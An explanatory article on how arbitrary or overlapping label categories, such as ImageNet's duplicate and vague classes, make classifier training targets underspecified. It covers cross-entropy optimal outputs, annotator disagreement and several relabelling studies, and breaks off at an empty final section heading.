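# Arbitrary label categories as underspecified training targets

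## What is a label ontology, and what makes one arbitrary?

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have already labelled with answers. Spam filters work this way, as does much of the software that looks for tumours in scans. If the answers come from a fixed list of categories, the program is called a classifier, and someone has to write the list before training can start. These lists often contain two names for the same thing, categories that overlap, and boundaries that nobody defined. A model can still learn from labels like these, but it is not obvious what it learns.

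A supermarket scale with a camera can use a classifier to recognise fruit and vegetables. The classifier takes in a picture, scores every product on the shop's list, and prints a sticker for the product with the highest score. To train it, the shop needs thousands of photographs, each with a label, which is the name of a product on the list ("lemon"). An annotator is a person who supplies or checks labels, here perhaps a shop assistant. The label ontology is the list itself, together with any definitions ("nectarines count as peaches") and any relations among its entries (a cherry tomato is a kind of tomato).

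The scale prints one sticker per bag. That is the single-label assumption, the rule that exactly one category is correct for each item, and it works well until a customer puts lemons and limes in the same bag. A different difficulty arises when annotators disagree. Suppose ten assistants look at a photograph of a greenish citrus fruit, and seven of them say "lime" and three say "lemon". The majority label is "lime", and the three other votes vanish. A soft label keeps them, as a training target of 70% lime and 30% lemon. (The shares that the shop would get if it could ask every possible assistant are the annotator distribution for that photograph. Ten votes give an estimate of it.)

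The shop wants a scale that can tell lemons from limes, and that distinction is the intended concept. But the software gets labels, which depend on how the shop found its photographs, the instructions, the screen on which the assistants clicked, the assistants themselves, and the rule for combining their answers. Practitioners call these labels "ground truth", which Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) define as the "assumed correct labels" for training and evaluating models.

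### How ImageNet got its thousand classes

The best-documented label ontology belongs to ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used to train and compare image classifiers since 2010. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000-class version is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took the categories for *ImageNet* from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" sits below "dog". For each synset, they sent the synonyms to several image search engines. They also added words from higher in the hierarchy ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed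 the right thing, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidate images per synset and paid people to remove the wrong ones.

Those people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each worker saw a set of candidate images, the definition of one synset and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained such an object, whatever else was in the picture. An image was included if it received a "convincing majority" of the votes. The number of votes needed depended on the category. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that an image showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat.

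*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that each picture had its label before any worker looked at it, because the label was the synset whose query had retrieved the picture. The workers could accept or reject that label, but they never chose between categories and did not know what the other categories were. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car". Someone asked only "is there a passenger car here?" might well say yes, but would not if they saw "school bus" beside it.

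The thousand classes were selected from this larger stock, which had grown to 21,841 synsets by 2014. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they chose the classes for an annual competition. In the first year they drew synsets at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321 classes, partly because entrants now had to draw a box around the object, which can't usefully be done for a class like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list, which includes 120 breeds, has not changed since.

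Russakovsky and colleagues used two safeguards, but neither ensures that an image belongs to only one class. They allowed no class to be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy, which they described as there being no overlap. This rule excludes only the overlaps that WordNet records. They also checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. Precision is the share of images in a class that belong there, and an image can belong equally well to two classes.

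A class list that someone drew partly at random and then filled with dog classes is only mildly arbitrary. It limits what a model can name, but it doesn't make clear classes any less clear. Arbitrary boundaries between classes cause trouble for learning. A boundary is arbitrary where neither the image nor the definitions settle which of two labels is right, so the label depends on some accident of the labelling process. Volkov and colleagues use the word in this sense. They write that where several labels are valid, the choice of one is "often arbitrary" because it typically depends on the search query and not on anything in the image.

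### How a list goes wrong

ImageNet has a class "sunglasses" and a class "sunglass". WordNet defines the singular as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, which would make a good category of its own. That meaning was lost somewhere between the image search and the workers' labeling. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that both classes now consist of pictures of sunglasses. "Laptop" and "notebook" are another duplicate pair, but their definitions overlapped from the start, and Tsipras and colleagues found that even the Wikipedia links for the two classes overlapped. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) accept either word for the other when they score a model.

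One class can also contain another. An African elephant with tusks is a "tusker", and ImageNet has both classes because the ancestor rule did not exclude the pair. Other classes overlap only partly. "Cardigan" and "wool" are both classes, so a woollen cardigan has two correct labels, while a cotton one has only one. A class can also name a part of another class's object, so a photograph of a computer keyboard nearly always shows a "space bar" too.

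Sometimes the classes are fine, but a picture contains objects from several of them. Kisel and colleagues show a photograph labeled "computer mouse" in which objects from at least eleven other classes are visible, including a monitor, a printer, a desk and an iPod. The problem in such cases is the assumption that each picture has a single label. A rule to label the main object would help only a little, because people disagree about which object is the main one, and many pictures have several that are about equally prominent.

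Some class names do not match their pictures. ImageNet's validation set, which is held out for evaluation, has 50 images per class, and all 50 in the class "canoe" show kayaks. ImageNet has no class "kayak". Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name, and it got 48% of these images right when the class was named "canoe". When they changed only the name, to "kayak", it got all of them right.

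Vague boundaries are harder to repair, since there may be no fact about where they lie. The title of *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel that was labeled "dough" but that a model classified as "bagel". English speakers don't ordinarily need to decide when one becomes the other, but a classifier with both labels has to draw the line somewhere.

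Finally, some items fit no class. Kisel and colleagues found voles and tayras among ImageNet's weasel, mink and polecat images, though the list has no class for either animal. Volkov and colleagues put the share of validation images without any valid class at 3.8%. An ordinary classifier can only choose from its thousand classes, so it gives a vole whichever label scores highest.

### Slips, unclear items and unclear categories

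Carelessness is sometimes the reason a label looks wrong or two annotators disagree. For example, one ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier". Volkov and colleagues call this an obvious error, and anyone who looks at the photograph again will agree.

They also show two photographs of white cream on skin. One shows stripes on a face with what looks like a festival in the background, which suggests body paint. The other shows a woman in a bikini on a beach, which suggests sunscreen. But the cream in either picture could be body paint or sunscreen. The photographs do not contain enough information to tell, even though the two categories are distinct and nobody has been careless.

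The ImageNet label "weasel" is ambiguous. In British usage, the word covers a few small species. In American usage, it can include the whole family, including the mink, the polecat and the black-footed ferret, each of which has its own ImageNet class. Even an expert who can see a mink clearly can't say whether "weasel" is a correct label for it until someone decides which meaning applies.

A practical way to tell these failures apart is by their remedies. A slip can be outvoted by adding more annotators. An ambiguous item needs more information, such as a second photograph. An ill-defined category needs a decision from whoever owns the list. Voting can't replace that decision, because a vote on whether a mink is a weasel would mostly measure how many of the voters use "weasel" in its American sense.

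Using the majority label treats all of this as annotator error. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) objected to the practice and proposed separate measures for the worker, the item and the category. Annotators read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes", or chose "none" or "other". On one sentence, all thirteen votes went to the same relation. On another, twelve votes were spread over five options, and "other" won with four. Majority labels would hide this difference. With the full counts, a worker who agrees with nobody across many sentences looks unreliable, while a sentence on which reliable workers disagree looks unclear. If workers keep choosing the same two relations together, the problem may lie with the relations. This happened with "cause" and "side effect", which are defined differently, but neither experts nor laypeople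 could tell which of the two a given sentence expressed.

Later work on language data divides the sources of disagreement in much the same way. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces disagreement to uncertain sentence meaning, underspecified guidelines or annotator behaviour. Some of the schemes reviewed in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) add subjectivity as a separate source.

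Researchers disagree about whether better instructions can fix an unclear category. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats underspecified guidelines as a flaw in task design that clearer wording can fix. Aroyo and Welty found that more precise guidelines removed the disagreement without improving the annotations, because people had to make choices they did not believe in. Both can be true. Writing the boundary down helps if the designers know where they want it, but otherwise a stricter rule sets an arbitrary boundary and agreement rises anyway. Designers also can't count on spotting the gaps beforehand. Volkov and colleagues started from a thorough analysis of ImageNet's problems and expected it to be enough for reliable guidelines, but they had to revise their class definitions repeatedly during annotation.

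### Underspecified targets

A training target is underspecified when several different concepts fit it equally well. A concept here is a rule that assigns a label to every possible item. Two rules can match the labels in a training set equally well and still disagree about items outside it, and the labels then give no reason to prefer either. For example, if a training set's "canoe" pictures all looked like those in ImageNet's validation set, the concepts "kayak", "narrow boat with a paddler in it" and "the sort of picture that search engines return for the word canoe" would all fit the labels.

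Every finite set of examples leaves some rules undecided in this way. Usually the designers know which rule they meant and can add an example that separates the candidates, such as an empty kayak on a roof rack. An arbitrary boundary is a harder problem because the designers have no intended rule. More pictures of sunglasses from the same search queries will not show how "sunglass" was supposed to differ from "sunglasses".

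This matters to anyone who wants an AI system to follow an intended concept, because training rewards agreement with the labels, and the concept affects training only through them. Tsipras and colleagues describe ImageNet as a proxy for the real task of recognising objects, and they found that it differs systematically from that task. For sunglasses, the mismatch does little harm. A developer who trains a model to refuse "harmful" requests has a much shorter list of labels, perhaps two, and the boundary between them is at least as hard to define as the one between dough and bagel. A good score on held-out examples is only limited evidence that the model learned the intended concept, since those examples normally come from the same labelling process, and rules that give the same answers on the training data will mostly give the same answers on them too.

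## What does a training loss ask for when labels conflict?

To train a classifier, a program repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. If two pictures look alike but have different labels, no output matches both, and the formula for the loss determines where between them the model's output ends up.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

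$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $q_k$ is its probability. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. With two classes, they depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 60%, a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, and no finite gap gives it 100%.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For one picture with the label $y$, it is $-\ln q_y$, so it depends only on $q_y$, the probability the model gave that label. The loss is 0.11 nats (units of the natural logarithm) when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01.

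### The output with the lowest average loss

Take a single picture, and suppose that the labelling process could run on it again and again. Let $p_k$ be the share of runs in which the picture gets the label $k$. The model's average loss over those runs is

$$L(q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k .$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ splits this into two parts:

$$L(q) = \Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big) + \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

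The part in brackets is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. It depends only on the labelling process, so training can't lower it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the process. It is never negative. This follows from the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Putting $t = q_k/p_k$ gives

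$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} \le \sum_k p_k \Big(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\Big) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k = 0 .$$

The divergence is therefore zero when $q_k = p_k$ for every class, and positive otherwise. This still holds when some classes have $p_k = 0$, although those classes drop out of the sums.

The average loss on this picture is therefore lowest when the model outputs exactly the label probabilities, and the remaining loss is their entropy. The same is true of every other picture, so a model that can set its output for each picture separately minimizes the overall loss by doing this for all of them. The derivation doesn't use the meaning of the labels. The probabilities $p_k$ come from the actual labeling process, including its search queries, instructions and hurried workers, so the best output reproduces the effects of all of them.

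Meteorologists met the same mathematics when they wanted to grade forecasts. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution of outcomes can't lower the expected penalty by announcing a different one. It is strictly proper if announcing anything else always makes the expected penalty worse. (The standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), counts high scores as good, so it has a maximum where this version has a minimum.)

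Cross-entropy and Brier's squared error are both strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel also give the converse, that strictly proper rules are the only losses for which the label probabilities are always the single best output. Switching between strictly proper losses therefore doesn't change the target, but switching to an improper loss would. Suppose the penalty were $1 - q_y$, and 60% of the labels for a picture were "laptop" while the other 40% were all one other label. The average penalty would be $0.6 - 0.2q$, where $q$ is the probability given to "laptop". This is lowest at $q = 1$, so the best output would ignore 40% of the labels.

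### Two names for one object

Take ImageNet's duplicate classes "laptop" and "notebook". Suppose that 60% of a dataset's pictures of portable computers have the label "laptop", 40% have the label "notebook", and nothing in a picture predicts which. The best output for every such picture is 0.6 and 0.4. Its average loss is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.673 \text{ nats.}$$

An even split would give an average loss of 0.693 nats, which is barely worse. A model that gave "laptop" 90% every time would do much worse, averaging 0.984 nats, because its loss would be high on every example labeled "notebook".

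Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's most probable class matches the label. A model that always ranks "laptop" first scores 60%. No model has a higher expected accuracy on new pictures, whatever its size or training time, because the pictures contain no clue to the label.

The 60/40 split may only reflect how many pictures the dataset's builders collected for each word, not anyone's judgement about computers. If the search engines returned the same kinds of picture for both words, collecting 3,000 pictures for "laptop" and 2,000 for "notebook" would produce a 60/40 split. Collecting equal numbers would make it 50/50 and limit accuracy to 50%.

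Now suppose several annotators choose between the two words for each picture, each independently picking "laptop" with probability 0.6. If the builders publish only the majority label, the best output becomes the probability that a majority picks "laptop".

| Labels used for training | Best output for "laptop" | Lowest loss (nats) | Highest expected accuracy on such labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 0.600 | 0.673 | 60.0% |
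| Majority of 3 annotators | 0.648 | 0.649 | 64.8% |
| Majority of 11 annotators | 0.753 | 0.558 | 75.3% |
| Majority of a very large group | close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 100% |
| The two classes merged into one | 1 (for the merged class) | 0 | 100% |

Accuracy rises only because the labels changed. The pictures are the same, and the annotators have learned nothing new about portable computers.

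*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes how majority voting affects a simple two-class model. A model trained on majority labels still finds the right boundary, but its raw scores are too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. Training on every individual label avoids this error if the model has the right mathematical form. If it does not, majority labels can locate the boundary more reliably. The analysis assumes that all annotators share one underlying boundary and differ only in how noisily they apply it. This is reasonable for many tasks, but not for choosing between "laptop" and "notebook", because there is no underlying boundary between those categories.

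Soft labels preserve the split between annotators. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that cross-entropy against a soft label equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so the loss is lowest only when the model predicts the annotator distribution. For the portable computers, that is again 0.6 and 0.4, the same target as training on each vote separately.

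Merging the classes brings the loss down to zero because every picture then has the same label. A well-trained model with unmerged labels gives the same result when its two outputs are added, since they sum to 1. A developer who keeps the individual labels can therefore merge the classes or take the majority later, but the split usually can't be recovered from the majority labels alone. If the builders did intend a distinction, for example that a notebook is thinner and lighter, merging removes it, while a majority vote replaces it with whichever word is more popular.

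### Different concepts behind the same frequencies

With "laptop" and "notebook", people disagree only about a word. The minks in ImageNet are a harder case, because people disagree about which animals a category includes. Suppose annotators look at photographs of minks and say whether each shows a weasel, and 60% of the answers are "yes". Two different groups of people could have given these answers. In one, 60% of the annotators use "weasel" in its broad American sense and always say yes, while the other 40% use the narrow British sense and always say no. In the other group, nobody has a rule, and everyone says yes to each photograph with probability 0.6.

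If a randomly chosen member of the group labels each photograph, every photograph has a 60% chance of a "yes" in both cases, so the expected loss is the same function. Neither more labels of this kind nor a better model will distinguish the two cases. But a designer would want to treat them differently. The consistent group has two clear concepts, so the designer can choose one and keep only the answers of the people who use it. The inconsistent group's answers contain no rule to select, so the designer would have to write one and teach it.

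Ordinary agreement statistics don't distinguish the two cases, because two different people drawn from a large group agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time in both. But a consistent annotator gives two minks the same label 100% of the time, while an inconsistent one does so only 52% of the time. So recording who gave each label would be enough to tell the cases apart, provided that each person labels several minks.

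Knowing who gave each label is not always enough to tell stable judgements from random ones, though. An annotator might have a firm view of each photograph ("this one looks weaselly"), but if those views varied from one photograph to the next, the answers would look random. Only asking the same person about the same photograph again, after they had forgotten their first answer, would show that their answers were stable.

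In studies that collected such data, real annotators fell somewhere between the two groups. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts came from four tasks, including offensive language and sentiment, and earlier annotators had often disagreed on them. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a similar pattern for numerical judgements of unclear pictures. After five months, people's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier scores, compared with about 0.67 between different people. In both studies, some of the apparent disagreement between people would also appear if one person answered twice.

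An annotator's confidence is a poor guide to this kind of stability. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose just one in 83% of their responses, and much of the variation was between people who each gave a clear answer. That is consistent with annotators following different rules. But the same person might give a different clear answer next month, and a single round of labels can't rule that out.

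Repeated judgements by the same annotator are also hard to interpret. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use them to distinguish subjective texts, where people disagree but each person answers consistently, from ambiguous ones, where even the same person's answers vary. But when two experts sorted the same texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, they often disagreed, and their final categories had no significant relation to the agreement figures. An annotator may also change an answer because the rule they are following has shifted. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven narrative functions, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The sequence of labels was similar in both rounds but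 shifted by one step, which random choice would be unlikely to produce.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used annotator identities and repeated judgements to divide label variation among the item, the annotator and the occasion. Their data came from four people who labelled 500 sentence pairs, explained each label, and two months later judged all the labels and explanations, including their own. When the analysis counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the item had the largest effect, with a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 for the annotator and 0.22 for the occasion. When it counted only labels that the annotators who gave them later rejected, the order reversed, with 1.19 for the annotator and 0.05 for the item. Four annotators are too few for a precise estimate of how much people vary. Still, the reversal suggests that extra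 data alone will not settle where the errors lie, because someone must first decide whether each item has one correct label for everyone or a correct label for each annotator.

Knowing which annotator gave each label can also reveal problems with the label ontology. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) finds that people differ in which neighbouring emotions they merge and which they keep apart, even after allowing for how many labels each person tends to give. Pooled counts would hide this. Few projects collect the data needed to look for such patterns over time. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

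Some methods try to recover "clean" labels from noisy ones by mathematics alone, and they run into the same obstacle. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that many combinations of true labels and error rates produce the same observed frequencies. If 60% of the labels are "weasel" and 40% are "mink", every animal might be a weasel that annotators mislabel 40% of the time, or 60% might be weasels and the annotators might make no mistakes. The method chooses among the combinations by assuming that every class has prototypes, examples that clearly belong to it. Statistical models of annotator error need weaker assumptions if annotators label the same items. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), three people who label enough items in common can suffice, provided that their labels carry information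 about every true class. Both conditions fail for "laptop" and "notebook", because no picture is clearly a laptop and not a notebook, and annotators' choices can't carry information about a difference that doesn't exist.

### When a network fits every label

In the derivation, each picture could receive many labels. A real training set usually contains each picture once, with one label, and the training loss for that picture is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 100%. Photographs of portable computers differ in small ways, such as a sticker on the lid or a reflection in the screen. A large network can use these details to memorize the label of each photograph, and its training loss then falls far below 0.673, towards zero. Networks can even fit labels that experimenters assigned at random. On new photographs, these details don't help predict the label, and the average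 loss can't go below 0.673. A network that gave "laptop" a probability of 99% on all of them would have an average loss of 1.85.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) tested how a network trained on conflicting labels classifies new pictures. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the classes with two labels, "animal" and "object". They then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object" and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set. The best policy for new cats is to call them all animals, because 70% of the training cats had that label. Instead, the network called about 30% of new cats objects, as if it had drawn each cat's label at random with the training frequencies. Other animals were largely unaffected, although no label identified which animals were cats. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks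 Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) had already argued that predictions would follow the distribution of the noisy labels.

If the pattern carried over to portable computers, the network would answer "laptop" for 60% of new pictures and "notebook" for 40%, regardless of their actual labels. Its accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, below the 60% it could get by always answering "laptop".

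The effect depends on how the network was trained and on the size of the dataset. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, it disappeared when they stopped training before the network had fitted all the wrong labels. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) contrasts older image classifiers, which fitted small datasets exactly, with models trained on massive ones. With that much data, the training loss is nearly the same as the loss on new examples, so fitting accidents of the training sample brings little gain, and the label probabilities predict the model's outputs better.

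A model can also miss the ideal because it is too simple. The derivation assumes that the model's output can be set separately for each input, and Błasiok and colleagues give an example where this fails for logistic regression, a basic classifier. The input is a single number. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other, equally common, from −1 to 3. The correct probability is 0.5 where the classes overlap, between −1 and 1, and 0 or 1 elsewhere. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it gets these probabilities wrong even with unlimited data.

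### Many predictors or many concepts

The term "underspecification" came into machine learning through *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They note that related ideas already existed under names such as "predictive multiplicity".

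One of their examples is an epidemic model. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate that depends on how easily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of these values give the same growth rate, so the early data can't show which pair is correct. Two pairs that fitted the early cases equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the trained networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

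D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data favour the wrong predictor. For example, a skin cancer classifier came to rely on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. Retraining it would produce the same flaw, because the ink helps predict the labels. In an underspecified pipeline, each new run can have a different flaw.

Later work has found the same thing in other kinds of training. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied classifiers that adapt to unfamiliar images without labels by making their own predictions more certain. Five runs with different seeds ended with nearly the same average uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

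All these cases have a right answer. A pixelated dog is still a dog, so a developer can test the 50 networks on pixelated images and keep the best one. When a class boundary is undefined, the labels fit several concepts even if only one predictor is best. For the mink photographs, a single output, 0.6 for "weasel" and 0.4 against, gives the lowest loss. Fifty networks could all reach it and agree on every new photograph, but the designers would still not have decided whether a mink is a weasel.

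The two problems can also occur together. The fifty networks might agree on ordinary photographs of minks but disagree on pixelated ones, and there is no correct answer to score them against until someone defines "weasel".

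## What did relabelling ImageNet find?

Since 2020, several teams have relabelled some or all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and most of the projects let an image have several labels. The photographs stay the same, so anyone can compare the new labels with the original ones image by image. The teams all found wrong labels and images that deserve more than one label, but they disagree about how many. The published share of images with several labels ranges from 11.0% to 33.3%.

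### Letting models suggest the labels

Nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, so a relabelling project needs to show annotators a short list. Beyer and colleagues used the predictions of image classifiers to make these lists for their "Reassessed Labels", or ReaL. They started with 19 models, had five computer vision experts label 256 images, and searched for a smaller group of models whose predictions still included nearly every label the experts had chosen. They found a group of six that covered 97.1% of the experts' labels, with an average of 7.4 candidates per image.

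If all six models agreed with the original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it without showing the image to anyone. That left 24,889 images, about half the set. Five crowd workers judged each of these, with up to eight candidate labels at once. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure that a label applied, "no" if they were 95% sure that it did not, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model estimated how reliable each worker was and combined the five answers into a single decision. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, because telling species apart often takes an expert. Beyer and colleagues discarded the 3,163 images that ended up with no label, which left 46,837. On the ReaL labels, a model's answer is correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

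In the same year, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published labels for 20,000 of the images, and Vasudevan and colleagues estimated that roughly 20% of the images have more than one valid label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows Shankar's recommendations for scoring models against these labels. It leaves out problematic images and accepts a prediction that the annotators marked either "correct" or "unclear", which favours the model whenever a label is in doubt.

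Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked mainly for wrong labels rather than missing ones. They used an algorithm that compares a trained model's predictions with the existing labels, and it flagged 5,440 images where another class looked more plausible. Five Mechanical Turk workers then saw each image beside example pictures of the original class and the model's best alternative, and said whether it showed one, the other, both or neither. An image counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. By this rule 2,916 images were errors, about 6% of the validation set. But for 597 of them a majority had answered "both", so the original label was correct but incomplete.

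The same definition of an error inflates the better-known estimate that about 20% of the validation set has label errors. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 images, including 1,000 that the algorithm had not flagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the crowd workers. They found errors in 16% of the unflagged images, which raised the estimate for the whole validation set to that 20%. More than half of these errors were again pictures that showed both objects. Excluding all such pictures, the experts found wrong labels on 6.9% of the unflagged images and 28.3% of the flagged ones, which works out at about 9% of the validation set.

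The experts also found a weakness in the two-label question. Crowd workers tended to accept the model's alternative where the experts said neither label fitted, perhaps because the experts knew of a better class that was not shown.

### What specialists found

Crowd workers are least helpful with wild animals, which make up 27% of ImageNet's classes. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 wildlife specialists to review the 13,450 validation images in all 269 of these classes. The specialists judged whether the existing label was right, rather than choosing from candidate labels, and a tied vote counted in the existing label's favour. They still found 12.3% of the labels wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

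Some of the errors come from the class names. The kit fox is a particular species, but "kit" is also a word for any young fox. In that class, 92% of images are mislabelled, mostly because they show the young of other species. In the class "leaf beetle", 52% are mislabelled, and most of those show other kinds of beetle sitting on leaves. The specialists also found that 11.9% of the classes overlapped with another class and that 11.5% were unclear, meaning that they could not be certain which animals belonged.

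Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four classes from the weasel family for their 2024 list of ImageNet's flaws. The original label was correct for 68% of the images labelled mink, 44% of those labelled weasel, 32% of those labelled polecat and 2% of those labelled black-footed ferret. Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists had also found that 98% of the black-footed ferret labels were wrong. The species is rare, nocturnal and endangered, and most of the pictures in its class show domestic ferrets.

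An annotator who looks at one image at a time can't see some of the other flaws on the list. Of the 50 validation images of planetariums, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. Kisel and colleagues also found 29 pairs of validation images that are identical pixel for pixel but have different labels. Any classifier that gives identical inputs identical answers must get at least one image in each pair wrong. ImageNet's builders seem to have removed duplicates within each class but not across classes, which would explain why all the remaining pairs conflict. The pairs therefore can't be used to estimate how often two labels for the same picture would conflict in general. Another 797 validation images also appear in the training set under a different label, so a network that has memorised its training labels will get them wrong.

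Kisel and colleagues then compared the earlier relabellings with each other. More than one team had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, but the teams had given identical labels to only 33% of the whole set. For nearly 94% of those identically labelled images, they had confirmed the original label. They therefore agreed on changing the original label, or on calling it ambiguous, for only about 2% of the validation set. The comparison was somewhat strict, since it used Northcutt and colleagues' labels only where all five workers had agreed. Even so, two careful relabellings can correct the same image in different ways.

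### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues published the most thorough relabelling, ReImageNet, in August 2026. It is the only one of these projects in which people examined all 50,000 images. The team recruited and trained its own annotators, seven people aged 16 to 50. None was a professional in the subject matter, but they included dog enthusiasts and car buffs, and the team gave them classes they knew something about where possible. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project.

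The team divided the thousand classes into 97 groups, with a median of seven classes each, so annotators did not face them all at once. Most groups combined classes that share a parent in WordNet, so someone labelling one breed of terrier would also see the other terriers. The team had to correct the groups extensively by hand because WordNet's hierarchy is uneven. Dogs split neatly into terriers, hounds and retrievers, but the birds stayed in one group of 59 classes.

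Before labelling a group of classes, an annotator looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition in a shared table. In the original procedure, the definition came first. The order matters because a class's pictures may not match its definition. WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as the grain-bearing spikes of cereals, for example, but the great majority of the pictures in that class show maize. The annotators had to settle that discrepancy before they could label anything. They resolved difficult cases in a group chat with the researchers.

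For each image, the software proposed up to five boxes around objects and displayed the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked highest, with example pictures of each. Annotators could use or ignore these suggestions. They drew a box around every object that fit an ImageNet class and gave it one or more labels. They could also press "Not sure", or "None of ImageNet classes" if they were confident that nothing in the image fit any class. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images, without telling them, to check whether they applied the definitions consistently.

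The results divide the validation set as follows.

| New labels for the image | Original label is among them | Original label is not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None (no valid class) | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, the 12% whose original labels Volkov and colleagues count as incorrect. The middle row contains the 33.3% of images with several labels, and the bottom row contains the 3.8% with no valid class. The original label is both correct and complete for only 57% of the images.

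These numbers may still change slightly because the annotators are reviewing the images a second time, using the final guidelines and suggestions from stronger models. In an earlier count on the dataset's page, *ReImageNet*, 32.7% of images had several labels and 4.7% had no valid class. By August, the number with no valid class had fallen by more than 450.

### Why the counts differ

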